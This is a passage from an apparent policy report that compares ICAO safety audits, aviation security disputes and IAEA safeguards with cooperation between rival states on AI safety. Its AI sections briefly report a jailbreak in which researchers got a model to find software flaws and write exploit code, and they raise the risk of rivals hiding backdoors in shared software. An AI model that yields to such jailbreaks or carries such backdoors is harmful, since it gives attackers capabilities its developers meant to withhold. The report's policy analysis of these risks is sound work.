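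These measures give a government a commercial reason to hire inspectors and its airlines a reason to lobby for them. The pressure is weakest on countries whose airlines have no plans to fly to either market. The FAA rates a new country only after one of that country's airlines has applied to fly to the United States or to code-share.

### Did the audits reduce accidents?

ICAO tried to measure the effect in its report on 2022 to 2024. It took the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 and applied it to the growing traffic of later years. It then compared this projection with the actual number of fatal accidents, which fell after USOAP began.

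The gap between the two lines includes the effect of everything that improved after 1999. Manufacturers fitted better warning systems, airlines replaced old aircraft, and pilots trained in better simulators. The comparison has no control group of unaudited countries, so it cannot separate the effect of the audits from these other improvements. ICAO itself lists technology and other oversight measures among the causes. The analysis is consistent with a benefit from the audits but cannot show how large it was.

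The rise in scores is more direct evidence, though about oversight rather than accidents. Among the 159 states, average effective implementation rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. ICAO also compared successive audits of the same state. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.76 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.34 points, for an overall average gain of 4.94 points.

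ICAO interprets this as a tendency for states to improve with every new audit, but 44 per cent of the scores fell. Some of the rises and falls are probably due to chance. A state that did unusually badly the first time would tend to do better the next time even if it had changed little. The analysis does not estimate how the same states would have done without audits.

States can also learn to answer the audit questions without improving their supervision. ICAO's auditors found that authorities overseeing air traffic services often wrote technical guidance that mirrored the protocol questions and did not tell inspectors what to verify or how. An authority with such guidance may score higher without its inspectors finding more problems.

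The FAA offers similar evidence for its ratings. Two thirds of the authorities in its first assessments had deficiencies, whereas in 2022 90 per cent of countries with a rating were in Category 1. Many authorities probably did improve, since a rating is worth money to their airlines. But the two figures cover different groups of countries, because since 2013 the FAA has removed inactive countries from the list. At first it did so after four years without American services, code-shares or significant contact between the authorities, and since 2022 it has done so after two. When a Category 2 country gives up and is removed, the percentage in Category 1 rises without any improvement in safety.

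Accidents are too rare to show the effect of audits in a single country. Suppose a country's airlines make 50,000 departures a year. At the 2025 world rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures, they would have one fatal accident about every 180 years. At ten times that rate, they would have one about every 18 years. An audit that halved this higher rate would prevent about one fatal accident every 36 years, so nobody could tell from a decade of accident records whether it had worked.

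A researcher would have to combine data from many countries over many years and compare countries that had an audit or a downgrade with similar countries that did not. Finding similar countries is difficult because ICAO and the FAA both choose countries partly by risk. A downgraded country may have a worse accident record afterwards because of the same problems that led the FAA to downgrade it. It may also have fewer accidents because its airlines could not expand.

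Differences between regions suggest a connection between oversight and safety. Africa has low audit scores and the highest accident rate of any region, which IATA put at 7.86 per million flights in 2025, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. But poor countries also tend to have older aircraft, fewer navigation aids and less money for airports, all of which can cause accidents, and they find good oversight harder to afford. Africa's accident rate was 12.13 a year earlier. Oversight cannot have improved by a third in twelve months, so much of the fall must have other causes, including chance.

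Europe, by contrast, has a high average score, but ICAO counted 2.70 accidents per million departures there in 2025, above the world average of 2.2. Only one of the region's 25 accidents was fatal, and 12 involved turbulence or ground handling. The place of an accident is also a poor guide to who supervised the airline. All three accidents in Italy involved aircraft registered in Ireland, and an Italian-registered aircraft had its accident in Germany.

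There is therefore good evidence that the audits expose weak authorities. Scores have risen most for inspectors' qualifications and training and for the organisation of the authorities. We can reasonably expect the audits to make flying somewhat safer, since an inspector who grounds an unsafe aircraft may prevent a crash. But neither ICAO's analysis nor the FAA's figures can separate that benefit from the effects of the many other improvements in aviation.

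### Old scores and postponed visits

A state's high audit score does not certify its airlines, because a strong authority may miss a careless company. A well-run airline may also come from a country with a weak authority. IATA audits airlines separately. Similarly, jurisdictional certification, as proposed for AI, would assess states' regulation instead of each company, so a certified state could still have a company with an unsafe product.

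USOAP also depends on states letting the auditors in. By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members, all except Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. For Afghanistan and Iraq, the auditors had only examined documents. War explains some of these gaps, so the programme has least information about several countries where flying may be most dangerous. States postponed ten visits between 2022 and 2024 and seven in 2025. Assembly resolutions urge them to accept the planned dates, but ICAO cannot compel a government to issue visas or open its files.

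Staffing also limits how many audits ICAO can do. It had 114 auditors on its roster at the end of 2024, many of them on loan from member states, and it says demand exceeds its staff's capacity. It carried out 15 audits in 2025. At that rate it would take about thirteen years to audit every member once, compared with six years in the cycle that ended in 2010. Continuous monitoring was meant to make up for fewer visits, but it relies heavily on what states report about themselves.

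Some small states share inspectors through regional organisations, which ICAO has begun to assess as well. Each government remains responsible for the result and needs enough staff of its own to deal with the organisation's reports.

As audits become less frequent, the published scores get older. The FAA sees limited value in ICAO audit information more than two years old, and considers its own ratings unreliable after two years without close contact with the authority concerned. ICAO's website may show a score from an audit many years ago, even if most of the inspectors have since left. In July 2026 the programme's new head said there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO had not decided whether to introduce them.

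## Did aviation standards succeed because security was kept out?

Governments have brought security into ICAO many times, over hijackings, airliners that armed forces shot down and, most recently, the jamming of satellite navigation, although a common explanation for ICAO's success is that governments accept its technical rules because it leaves military matters alone. ICAO's auditors have no access to air forces, and it has never limited the weapons a state may own, but it has condemned states for how they used them.

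### Hijacking and Annex 17

Hijackers seized more than a hundred American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, and many ordered the pilots to fly to Cuba. The Chicago Convention had no provision on hijacking, so governments wrote new treaties at conferences that ICAO convened. The Hague Convention of 1970 requires each member to punish hijacking severely and to either extradite suspects or submit their cases to its own prosecutors. Like the Chicago Convention, it does not apply to state aircraft.

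Annex 17, which the Council adopted in 1974, made protection against hijackers a technical subject. Each state must name an authority responsible for aviation security, write a national programme and screen passengers and their cabin baggage. States that cannot comply file differences, as they do with other annexes. A government gives up no military advantage by installing metal detectors, and it gains when other governments install them, because a hijacker who boards in one country may land in another.

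Governments would not agree to punish one another through ICAO. The United States and Canada wanted a treaty that would let states act together against a country that sheltered hijackers, for example by cutting its air links. In 1973 ICAO held a diplomatic conference and a special Assembly in Rome, but neither produced an agreement. In 1978 the leaders of seven large industrial countries, meeting in Bonn outside ICAO, agreed to stop flights to any country that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers. In the early 1980s Britain, France and West Germany ended their air agreements with Afghanistan on these grounds.

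After the attacks of 11 September 2001, ICAO required reinforced cockpit doors on large airliners and began to audit states' aviation security. It does not publish the results, because a list of an airport's weaknesses would help an attacker. Other governments receive limited information, including warnings of the most serious failings, but passengers and journalists cannot press a government to correct faults they don't know about. The United States also sends its own inspectors to foreign airports with direct flights to American cities, and it can suspend the flights if an airport fails.

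Security measures can create safety risks. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit using a door designed to stop hijackers, then flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. ICAO writes the rules for preventing both accidents and attacks, so its experts can at least weigh the two dangers together.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007 and Article 3 bis

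On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. The Soviet government said the aircraft had been spying.

ICAO's investigators, who did not have the flight recorders, concluded in December that a navigation error had probably taken the aircraft off course. The Council condemned the shooting in March 1984. The Chicago Convention did not expressly forbid states to fire on civil aircraft, and in May a special Assembly unanimously adopted a new article, 3 bis. It requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and, when they intercept one, not to endanger the people on board. A state may still order an intruder to land, and it keeps its rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence. The article came into force in 1998,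 after 102 states ratified it.

Article 3 bis is the closest the Chicago Convention comes to security control, because it restricts what armed forces may do. But it covers only the use of weapons against civil aircraft, and states did not have to give up any fighter aircraft to comply.

Technical cooperation continued despite the dispute. In 1985 the Soviet Union, the United States and Japan agreed to improve communication between their air traffic control centres in the North Pacific. ICAO also revised its rules on interception. Soviet ships had secretly recovered the flight recorders. After Russia released them, ICAO completed its investigation in 1993 and found that the crew had flown for hours on a fixed compass heading without noticing the mistake.

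The Council was gentler with the United States in 1988, after the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. It deplored the loss of life but did not condemn the United States. The cases differed because the ship's crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Iran still found the response inadequate and took the case to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states. The two governments settled in 1996.

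### The diversion of Ryanair flight 4978

On 23 May 2021, Belarusian air traffic controllers falsely told the crew of a Ryanair flight from Athens to Vilnius that there was a bomb on board and recommended landing in Minsk. A Belarusian fighter took off while the airliner was in the air. After the landing, police arrested Roman Protasevich, an opposition journalist, and his companion Sofia Sapega.

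The ICAO Council ordered an investigation within days. In January 2022 the investigators reported that the threat was deliberately false, but they could not establish who was behind it. A Minsk controller who had left Belarus then gave them new evidence. In July the Council condemned the Belarusian government for an act of unlawful interference, the kind of offence that Annex 17 is meant to prevent. The annex assumes that governments protect airliners from criminals, but in this case a government committed the offence.

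The European Union had acted much sooner, closing its airspace and airports to Belarusian airlines in June 2021. ICAO could establish the facts, but governments had to impose the penalty by closing their airspace.

### The finding against Russia over MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. About 160 airliners had crossed the area that day before Ukraine closed the airspace. ICAO responded with guidance on how governments and airlines should assess the risk of flying near conflicts. It could do this without deciding who had fired the missile.

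In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, whose members are governments rather than judges. In May 2025 the Council agreed that their claims were "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO, and it issued its reasoned decision on 30 June. Pezzano (2026) notes in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that this was the Council's first decision on the merits of any dispute. The two countries also wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate over reparations, The Moscow Times (2025) reported.

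Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. It mainly relies on Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war, to argue that the Chicago Convention does not apply to armed conflict at all and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia also disputes the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the attribution of the attack.

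The Council had interpreted the exception more narrowly. It held that military operations do not violate Article 3 bis if they comply with the UN Charter or, in armed conflict, with international humanitarian law. A state that breaks those rules therefore cannot rely on the exception. Pezzano would go further and deny Article 89 to any state that started the war through aggression, because a wrongdoer should not profit from its own wrong. He concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, since no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

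If the ICJ accepts Russia's argument, Article 3 bis will give airliners little protection in wars, when they may need it most. If it upholds the Council, a body of aviation delegates will have the power to judge how states conduct hostilities. Neither ruling would settle how ICAO could enforce a finding against a large military power.

The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the Council politically biased and under Western control. The state news agency Prime, in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), reports that she said the Council's decision was frozen and the case had reached the merits. Article 86 of the Convention does suspend a Council decision of this kind during an appeal.

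Iran has also appealed to the ICJ in a similar dispute. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought the case to the Council over Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, which Iranian forces shot down in January 2020. The appeal concerns the Council's decision on Iran's preliminary objection (ICJ, 2025), so the dispute has not reached a finding on the merits.

### Russia's leased aircraft

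When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign companies owned more than 400 of the airliners that Russian airlines were flying. European sanctions required many of these companies to end their leases. In March a new Russian law let the airlines register the aircraft in Russia, and the airlines kept flying them while many were still registered in Bermuda or Ireland.

Article 18 of the Chicago Convention bars an aircraft from being validly registered in two states. The rule protects safety as well as property, because the state of registration must ensure that an aircraft is airworthy. Bermuda's authority withdrew its approval when it could no longer check the aircraft. In 2022, ICAO used its ordinary audit procedure to issue a significant safety concern against Russia in a dispute that arose from a war.

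The warning did not get the aircraft returned, but it made Russian airlines' foreign flights riskier because an owner could ask a court to seize an aircraft when it landed. The airlines therefore used the disputed aircraft mostly at home and on routes to countries unlikely to hold them.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Modern airliners find their position partly from satellites. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing sends false ones that make the receiver show the aircraft in the wrong place. Armed forces use both against drones and guided weapons, and the effects can extend far beyond the battlefield. Airliners have other means of navigation, so losing the signal does not by itself cause a crash.

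In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden complained to the ICAO Council about interference from Russia. Their evidence appears in ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025). Interference affected about 7.5 per cent of flights in their region in May 2024 and 27.4 per cent in April 2025, or 41,282 flights by 271 operators that April. An Air India flight from New Delhi to Amsterdam received false signals twice, near Smolensk and Rostov, before it reached European airspace.

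The complaining governments supplied these figures, but the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, also concluded that the signals came from Russian territory. Russia denies jamming. The six states accepted that a government may block satellite signals within its own territory for defence, but argued that doing so must not affect its neighbours or the airspace over the high seas.

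The Council wrote to Russia on 7 July 2025 and asked it to report within thirty days on what it had done. Russia did not reply. On 2 September the Council decided to report the matter to the Assembly as an infraction, under Article 54 of the Convention. On 3 October the Assembly condemned Russia and North Korea for interference, and ICAO said the incidents had continued despite the Council's repeated concerns. Reuters' *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) points out that ICAO has no policing powers.

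ICAO could condemn the interference but not stop it, because the jammers had military value to Russia. This is the clearest case of a safety rule failing when it conflicted with a military interest. The rule is modest, since it would let Russia keep the jammers and use them where the effects stayed within its borders.

### What the disputes cost ICAO

Russia lost its seat on the Council in a 2022 election but remained a member of ICAO. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025) incorrectly describes this as expulsion over the leased aircraft. Russia's delegate regretted "a purely political step", according to Aviación al Día's *Russia loses its seat on the ICAO Council* (2022). Russia ran again in September 2025 and received 87 of the 93 votes it needed, according to Gulf Daily News' *Moscow fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke*,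 so nearly half of the voting states still supported it.

The Assembly that refused Russia a seat and condemned its jamming also unanimously endorsed a global safety plan for 2026 to 2028, a new air navigation plan and a new aviation security plan, according to AirlineGeeks' *Unanimous Support for CORSIA at ICAO General Assembly* (2025). In November 2026 delegates from more than a hundred states met in Montreal to discuss the economics of air transport. They reaffirmed the need for international standards to keep rules from fragmenting and impeding flights across borders, according to Gibertini's *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members* (2026).

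The Assembly also filled four new Council seats that month, bringing the total to 40. Russia is not on the list of members in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026). According to the Ukrainian foreign ministry, Russia had not run for a seat, which the ministry counted as a success for its campaign to isolate Moscow.

The technical work continued, but the conflicts took up time, as ICAO's legal director has complained. In September 2026 Ukraine asked ICAO to help secure a complete ban on civil flights in Russian airspace, citing the growing number of Ukrainian drones there. Russia asked ICAO to condemn Ukraine for its warnings to pilots. According to Vesti.az's *Россия срочно обратилась в ICAO из-за угроз гражданской авиации*, ICAO had earlier said, without naming any state, that risks to airliners in conflict zones were growing.

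### Rival explanations for the success

These cases show that ICAO kept out only some security matters. It took on protection against hijackers with little difficulty, and it survived several disputes about attacks on airliners. But it stayed out of questions about the size and equipment of air forces, so no government had to choose between membership and military strength. This supports the view that separating safety standards from security control was one cause of ICAO's success.

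The evidence for separating technical rules from security control is incomplete, however, because no aviation body has ever combined technical rules with control of bombers. France proposed air transport unions in 1932 that would have done so, but they were never created. The Chicago conference left out security control and still failed to agree on fares and the number of flights. After 1945, specialised jet bombers and missiles made airliners converted into bombers less of a threat, so ICAO probably had less reason to police conversion than the League would have had.

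Every country with an airline gains from being connected to the others, and having the same rules in each country makes those connections cheaper and safer. Reynaert (2025), writing for the airlines' association IATA in *A Reflection on the Outcomes of ICAO's 42nd Assembly*, calls common standards "foundational to safety". The response to hijackings shows that this interest could outweigh hostility. The United States and Cuba had no diplomatic relations in 1973, yet they agreed that each would return or prosecute the other's hijackers.

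Russia's handling of its leased aircraft also supports this explanation. Russia broke the registration rule after sanctions had closed most Western destinations to its airlines, when it had less to lose. But the shared interest cannot be the whole explanation, because it did not produce a treaty in 1910, when governments already had usable technical rules.

Crashes may also push governments to act, because they are visible and kill people of many nationalities. The Assembly adopted Article 3 bis eight months after the loss of flight 007. But it took another fourteen years for enough states to ratify it, and Russia still has not accepted responsibility for the deaths on MH17. Experts also drafted many of the basic rules in 1910, before there were any airlines, without a disaster to prompt them. Public accidents seem to explain the speed of particular reforms better than the existence of a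 common system.

Much of the pressure on states to comply comes from other states' control of their territory. The European Union could punish Belarus because Belarusian airlines needed to cross EU airspace. But Belarus also used control of its territory to force down the Ryanair flight. Territorial control does not stop interference with satellite navigation, since Estonia can turn away a Russian airliner but not a radio signal. ICAO has had the least success with this interference, which suggests that states' power to keep aircraft out has mattered a great deal to its success with other problems.

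American market power is visible in the audits, because many governments have improved their oversight to gain or keep access to the United States. That power has limits, since ICAN wrote binding rules for two decades without American membership, and in 1973 the United States could not get a treaty on joint action against countries that sheltered hijackers. The 2025 vote against Russia is mixed evidence, because a European diplomat told Reuters that American pressure had contributed to the result, but Russia came within six votes of winning.

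Aircraft change slowly, which gave ICAO time to write standards. Airliners often stay in service for more than twenty years, so a rule that takes two years to adopt will still apply to most of the fleet. ICAO can also move faster when the remedy is equipment, and large airliners had to have the new cockpit doors within about two years of the 2001 attacks. Satellite interference changed much faster than aircraft do. The share of affected flights in the six states' region more than tripled in eleven months, and the remedy depended on Russian commanders rather than on manufacturers.

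The strongest explanation is that governments gained from common rules and could make others follow them by turning aircraft away. Keeping the standards separate from security control probably made it easier for states to join. American pressure strengthened enforcement from the 1990s, after nearly every state had joined.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear energy is a test of whether one organisation can both write safety standards and exercise security control. The first attempt, which failed, was a plan that Bernard Baruch, an American delegate, presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

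The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and destroyed before international controls began, and it would not give up its veto. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) emphasises its refusal of strict monitoring and sanctions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that attributes the refusal to a belief that the Baruch Plan would preserve American dominance. The two explanations are compatible, because the plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb and it did not. A UN commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

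The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had a smaller task. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology while discouraging the spread of weapons. According to Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Eisenhower also hoped to draw public attention away from military uses and to shape the emerging order. The agency's statute gave it the power both to write safety standards and to apply safeguards.

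The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards are mostly voluntary. They bind the agency in its own work and states in projects that it assists, but otherwise governments decide how far to put them into national law. Accidents have only partly strengthened the rules. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted treaties on early warning and emergency help. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 added binding but general duties for civil nuclear power stations. Members review each other's compliance but cannot impose penalties. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding rule on improving existing reactors, but governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

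Safeguards, by contrast, are legally binding on most countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The agency's governing board can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

Aviation has the opposite pattern, with strong common safety rules and no control of weapons. A likely reason is that countries can refuse to admit an unsafe airliner, but have little influence over a neighbouring government that licenses an unsafe reactor. A secret bomb programme threatens other states directly, so they have a strong reason to demand inspections. Safety rules are therefore not always easier to agree on than weapons controls.

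Nuclear control has partly succeeded. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its weapons and opened its programme to inspectors. But Iraq hid a weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1991, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. Trager notes that some critics believe help with peaceful nuclear technology has led some states to build weapons they would not otherwise have developed.

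The treaty also left the strongest states' weapons largely alone. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to negotiate about disarmament but do not have to accept the inspections required of other members. According to one argument in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Germany had rejected permanent inferiority at Geneva in 1933, but most states without nuclear weapons accepted an unequal bargain in return for access to peaceful technology and some protection from nuclear-armed neighbours.

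The IAEA's two functions have coexisted for more than sixty years under one governing board. Since September 2022 its staff have been stationed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine, which Russian troops occupy. They report on the plant's safety, while the agency's inspectors continue to check the nuclear material there. But safeguards take more than a third of the regular budget, several times as much as safety, and poorer members have long complained that verification takes priority over technical help.

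Governments also still disagree about where peaceful nuclear activity ends and military activity begins. Röhrlich writes that this disagreement was central to most proliferation crises, and that governments had to negotiate the line because the technology did not supply one. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or, by running it through more stages, for bombs. Inspectors therefore have to judge quantities, enrichment levels and a government's explanations, whereas the Chicago Convention simply excludes aircraft in military service.

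## Can technical AI safety be separated from strategic control?

Governments cannot treat military AI models as a separate class, as the Chicago Convention treats military aircraft, because a model that helps a hospital repair its software can also help an intelligence service break into that software. A government that wants to cooperate with a rival on safety alone has to consider what the rival would learn from each kind of safety work.

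### Locks for nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar question over its nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it told the Soviet Union about the basic design of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Safer Soviet weapons also made Americans safer, because an accidental explosion could have started a war.

In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States shared such techniques with some countries and not with others. He attributes much of the difference to the complexity of the technology. An engineer could explain the early locks in general terms without revealing how American weapons worked. Later locks were much more complex, and explaining them meant sharing practical know-how and details of the weapon. Specialists would do that only if they already trusted each other. American and Russian weapons laboratories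 had built that trust in the 1990s, but American and Chinese laboratories had much weaker ties, and China received less help.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also discusses the nuclear case, and recommends that US and Chinese experts start talking before their governments need an agreement. Such contacts are easily lost. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, competition between the two countries has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still met there in July 2026.

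Ding's distinction also applies to AI. A definition of an AI incident is like the early locks, because a few pages are enough to explain it. Training a model to behave well is more like the later locks, because laboratories learn much of the skill by trial and error, and engineers who taught it to a rival would also be teaching the rival how to train models.

### Four risks of cooperating with a rival

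Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out four ways in which joint safety research could harm a state:

- The research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- The rival may gain more capability from it than the state does.
- The work may expose secrets in other fields, such as the weak points of a country's computer networks.
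- The rival may use its access to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They apply these risks to four areas of research, and judge that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification methods and written protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. A protocol mostly records what all the parties already know. Verification usually confirms a claim already made, such as the amount of compute used in a training run. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a cluster of chips built for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Joint evaluations may require a state to show a rival how it gets the best performance from a model.

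The ranking is based on argument, not measurement, and does not account for how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. A subject may be safe to discuss with a rival partly because it matters little. The four areas are also broad. Software for running tests, such as the British institute's Inspect, falls under infrastructure but reveals almost nothing about any model.

### What a rival would gain from each kind of safety work

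A finer division has seven kinds of safety work, running roughly from those that help a rival least to those that help it most.

Incident categories are definitions, such as "a model entered a computer system without permission". A rival that adopts them gains a common vocabulary and a way to count incidents. Incident reports can reveal much more. An account of a break-in, for example, may describe the model's abilities and a weakness that others could exploit. For this reason, Bucknall and colleagues want any agreement to specify what information goes to whom.

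Checking that a developer has kept to a computing threshold reveals more than the threshold itself does. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees what equipment it has and how its owner protects it. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and limited the cameras to an agreed resolution. A device in a data centre could similarly report the total compute of a training run and nothing else. Such devices are at an early stage of development. A rival that helped to design one might build in a way to cheat, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying people to find faults in it.

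Standards for protecting model weights can be general enough to share. Countries already have common requirements for the hardware that protects secret codes, and each builds its own version. A company's actual defences have to stay secret, since a thief could use a description of them. Sharing good standards also has a drawback for intelligence agencies, because if a rival protects its weights better, both criminals and the sharing state's own spies will find them harder to steal.

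Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, small automated systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Sharing a classifier's details would not make a rival's model more capable, but it would let an attacker see which requests get through. These details are most useful to a state whose hackers depend on foreign models, because a state with strong models of its own can run them without safeguards.

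Alignment methods train a model to do what its developers intend, and some also improve its performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Sharing this method would give a rival a more reliable model, which its army would want as much as its companies would. The leading state might still share an alignment method if it thought a rival with models nobody could control was more dangerous than a rival with capable ones. The Americans reasoned in much the same way about the nuclear locks.

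Testing methods are sensitive because good testers try to draw out everything a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A test of dangerous abilities also gives developers a target, and a state that wants a model for cyberattacks could use the test to measure its progress.

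A rival who sees a model's test results learns directly how capable the model is. If the results include the individual tasks, the rival also learns what the model does well and what it still can't do. Tests run on a copy of a real power company's network would reveal that company's weaknesses too.

### One cyber test, read three ways

Suppose a government institute tests a new frontier model on 40 exercises in a closed practice network. In each exercise, the model must find a flaw in a computer system and use it to reach a marked file. The model completes 24 exercises with its safeguards off and 2 with them on. Its predecessor completed 6 with safeguards off.

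A safety official would look at both results. The result of 2 shows how much help an ordinary customer could get with an attack, and the result of 24 shows what could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. The official might ask the developer to strengthen the safeguards, protect the weights better and give defenders early access so they can repair their systems.

A rival's intelligence service would care most about the rise from 6 to 24 completed exercises. If its own country's best model completes 10, the service would learn that its country is behind and roughly by how much, and stealing the weights would become more attractive. It could also use the results for each exercise to decide which of its own systems to repair first.

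An export-control official would compare the 24 with what foreigners can already get. If a freely available foreign model completes 23, restricting the new model's export denies a rival almost nothing. If the best foreign model completes 10, the official has a stronger case for restricting the weights. The case for restricting the finished product is weaker, because foreign customers would get the version that completes 2 unless they bypassed its safeguards.

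The institute could report only that the safeguards prevented more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which would hide how capable the model is. But a foreign regulator could not tell from this whether the remaining attacks were trivial or serious, and would have to trust the institute.

A company's safety decisions can reveal its capabilities to rivals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially have access to its strongest cyber abilities. In explaining this precaution to customers, OpenAI also informed every foreign government that an American company had such a model.

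### Why aircraft were easier

Between the world wars, a government could arm an airliner, but the officials who certified it did not have to judge how well it would work as a bomber. They checked whether the wings would bear the load and whether the engines were reliable. Some of their measurements, such as weight, also mattered to air forces, but manufacturers advertised those figures to airlines anyway.

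The Allies measured military potential in 1922, when their Nine Rules capped the performance of German aircraft. Those limits were probably the closest aviation came to a dangerous-capability evaluation, but they were a form of security control, and ICAN left them out of its airworthiness rules.

A test of whether an AI model can carry out cyberattacks has more in common with the Nine Rules than with an airworthiness inspection, because it measures an ability that armed forces want. Other AI tests are closer to airworthiness inspections. A tester who checks whether a medical model recommends the wrong dose, or whether a model stops when its operator tells it to, learns little of military value.

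### The export-control order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the US Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, would run the tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that the order was voluntary in form but provided for the government to review models before release.

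A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

On the evening of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics about the security concern.

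The order followed a safety finding by researchers at Amazon, who had discovered a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then compared Fable with other models, as the export-control official in the example would have to do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration code. If so, the order denied foreign attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, at least for this jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with access to the same models and the Amazon report could check it.

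The government had some reason for caution. Fable contained the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that unlocked all of those abilities would have been far more serious than the one Amazon found, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find such a jailbreak eventually.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards. On 30 June the department lifted the controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the two models' "diversion risks".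 In export control, diversion means goods reaching people the exporter did not intend to supply.

S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

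The June order also affected safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release, and the order as worded would have barred the institute's foreign staff from the model along with Anthropic's foreign customers. The problem may recur. The administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that nobody outside knows whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, foreign institutes will not be able to find faults in American models before release.

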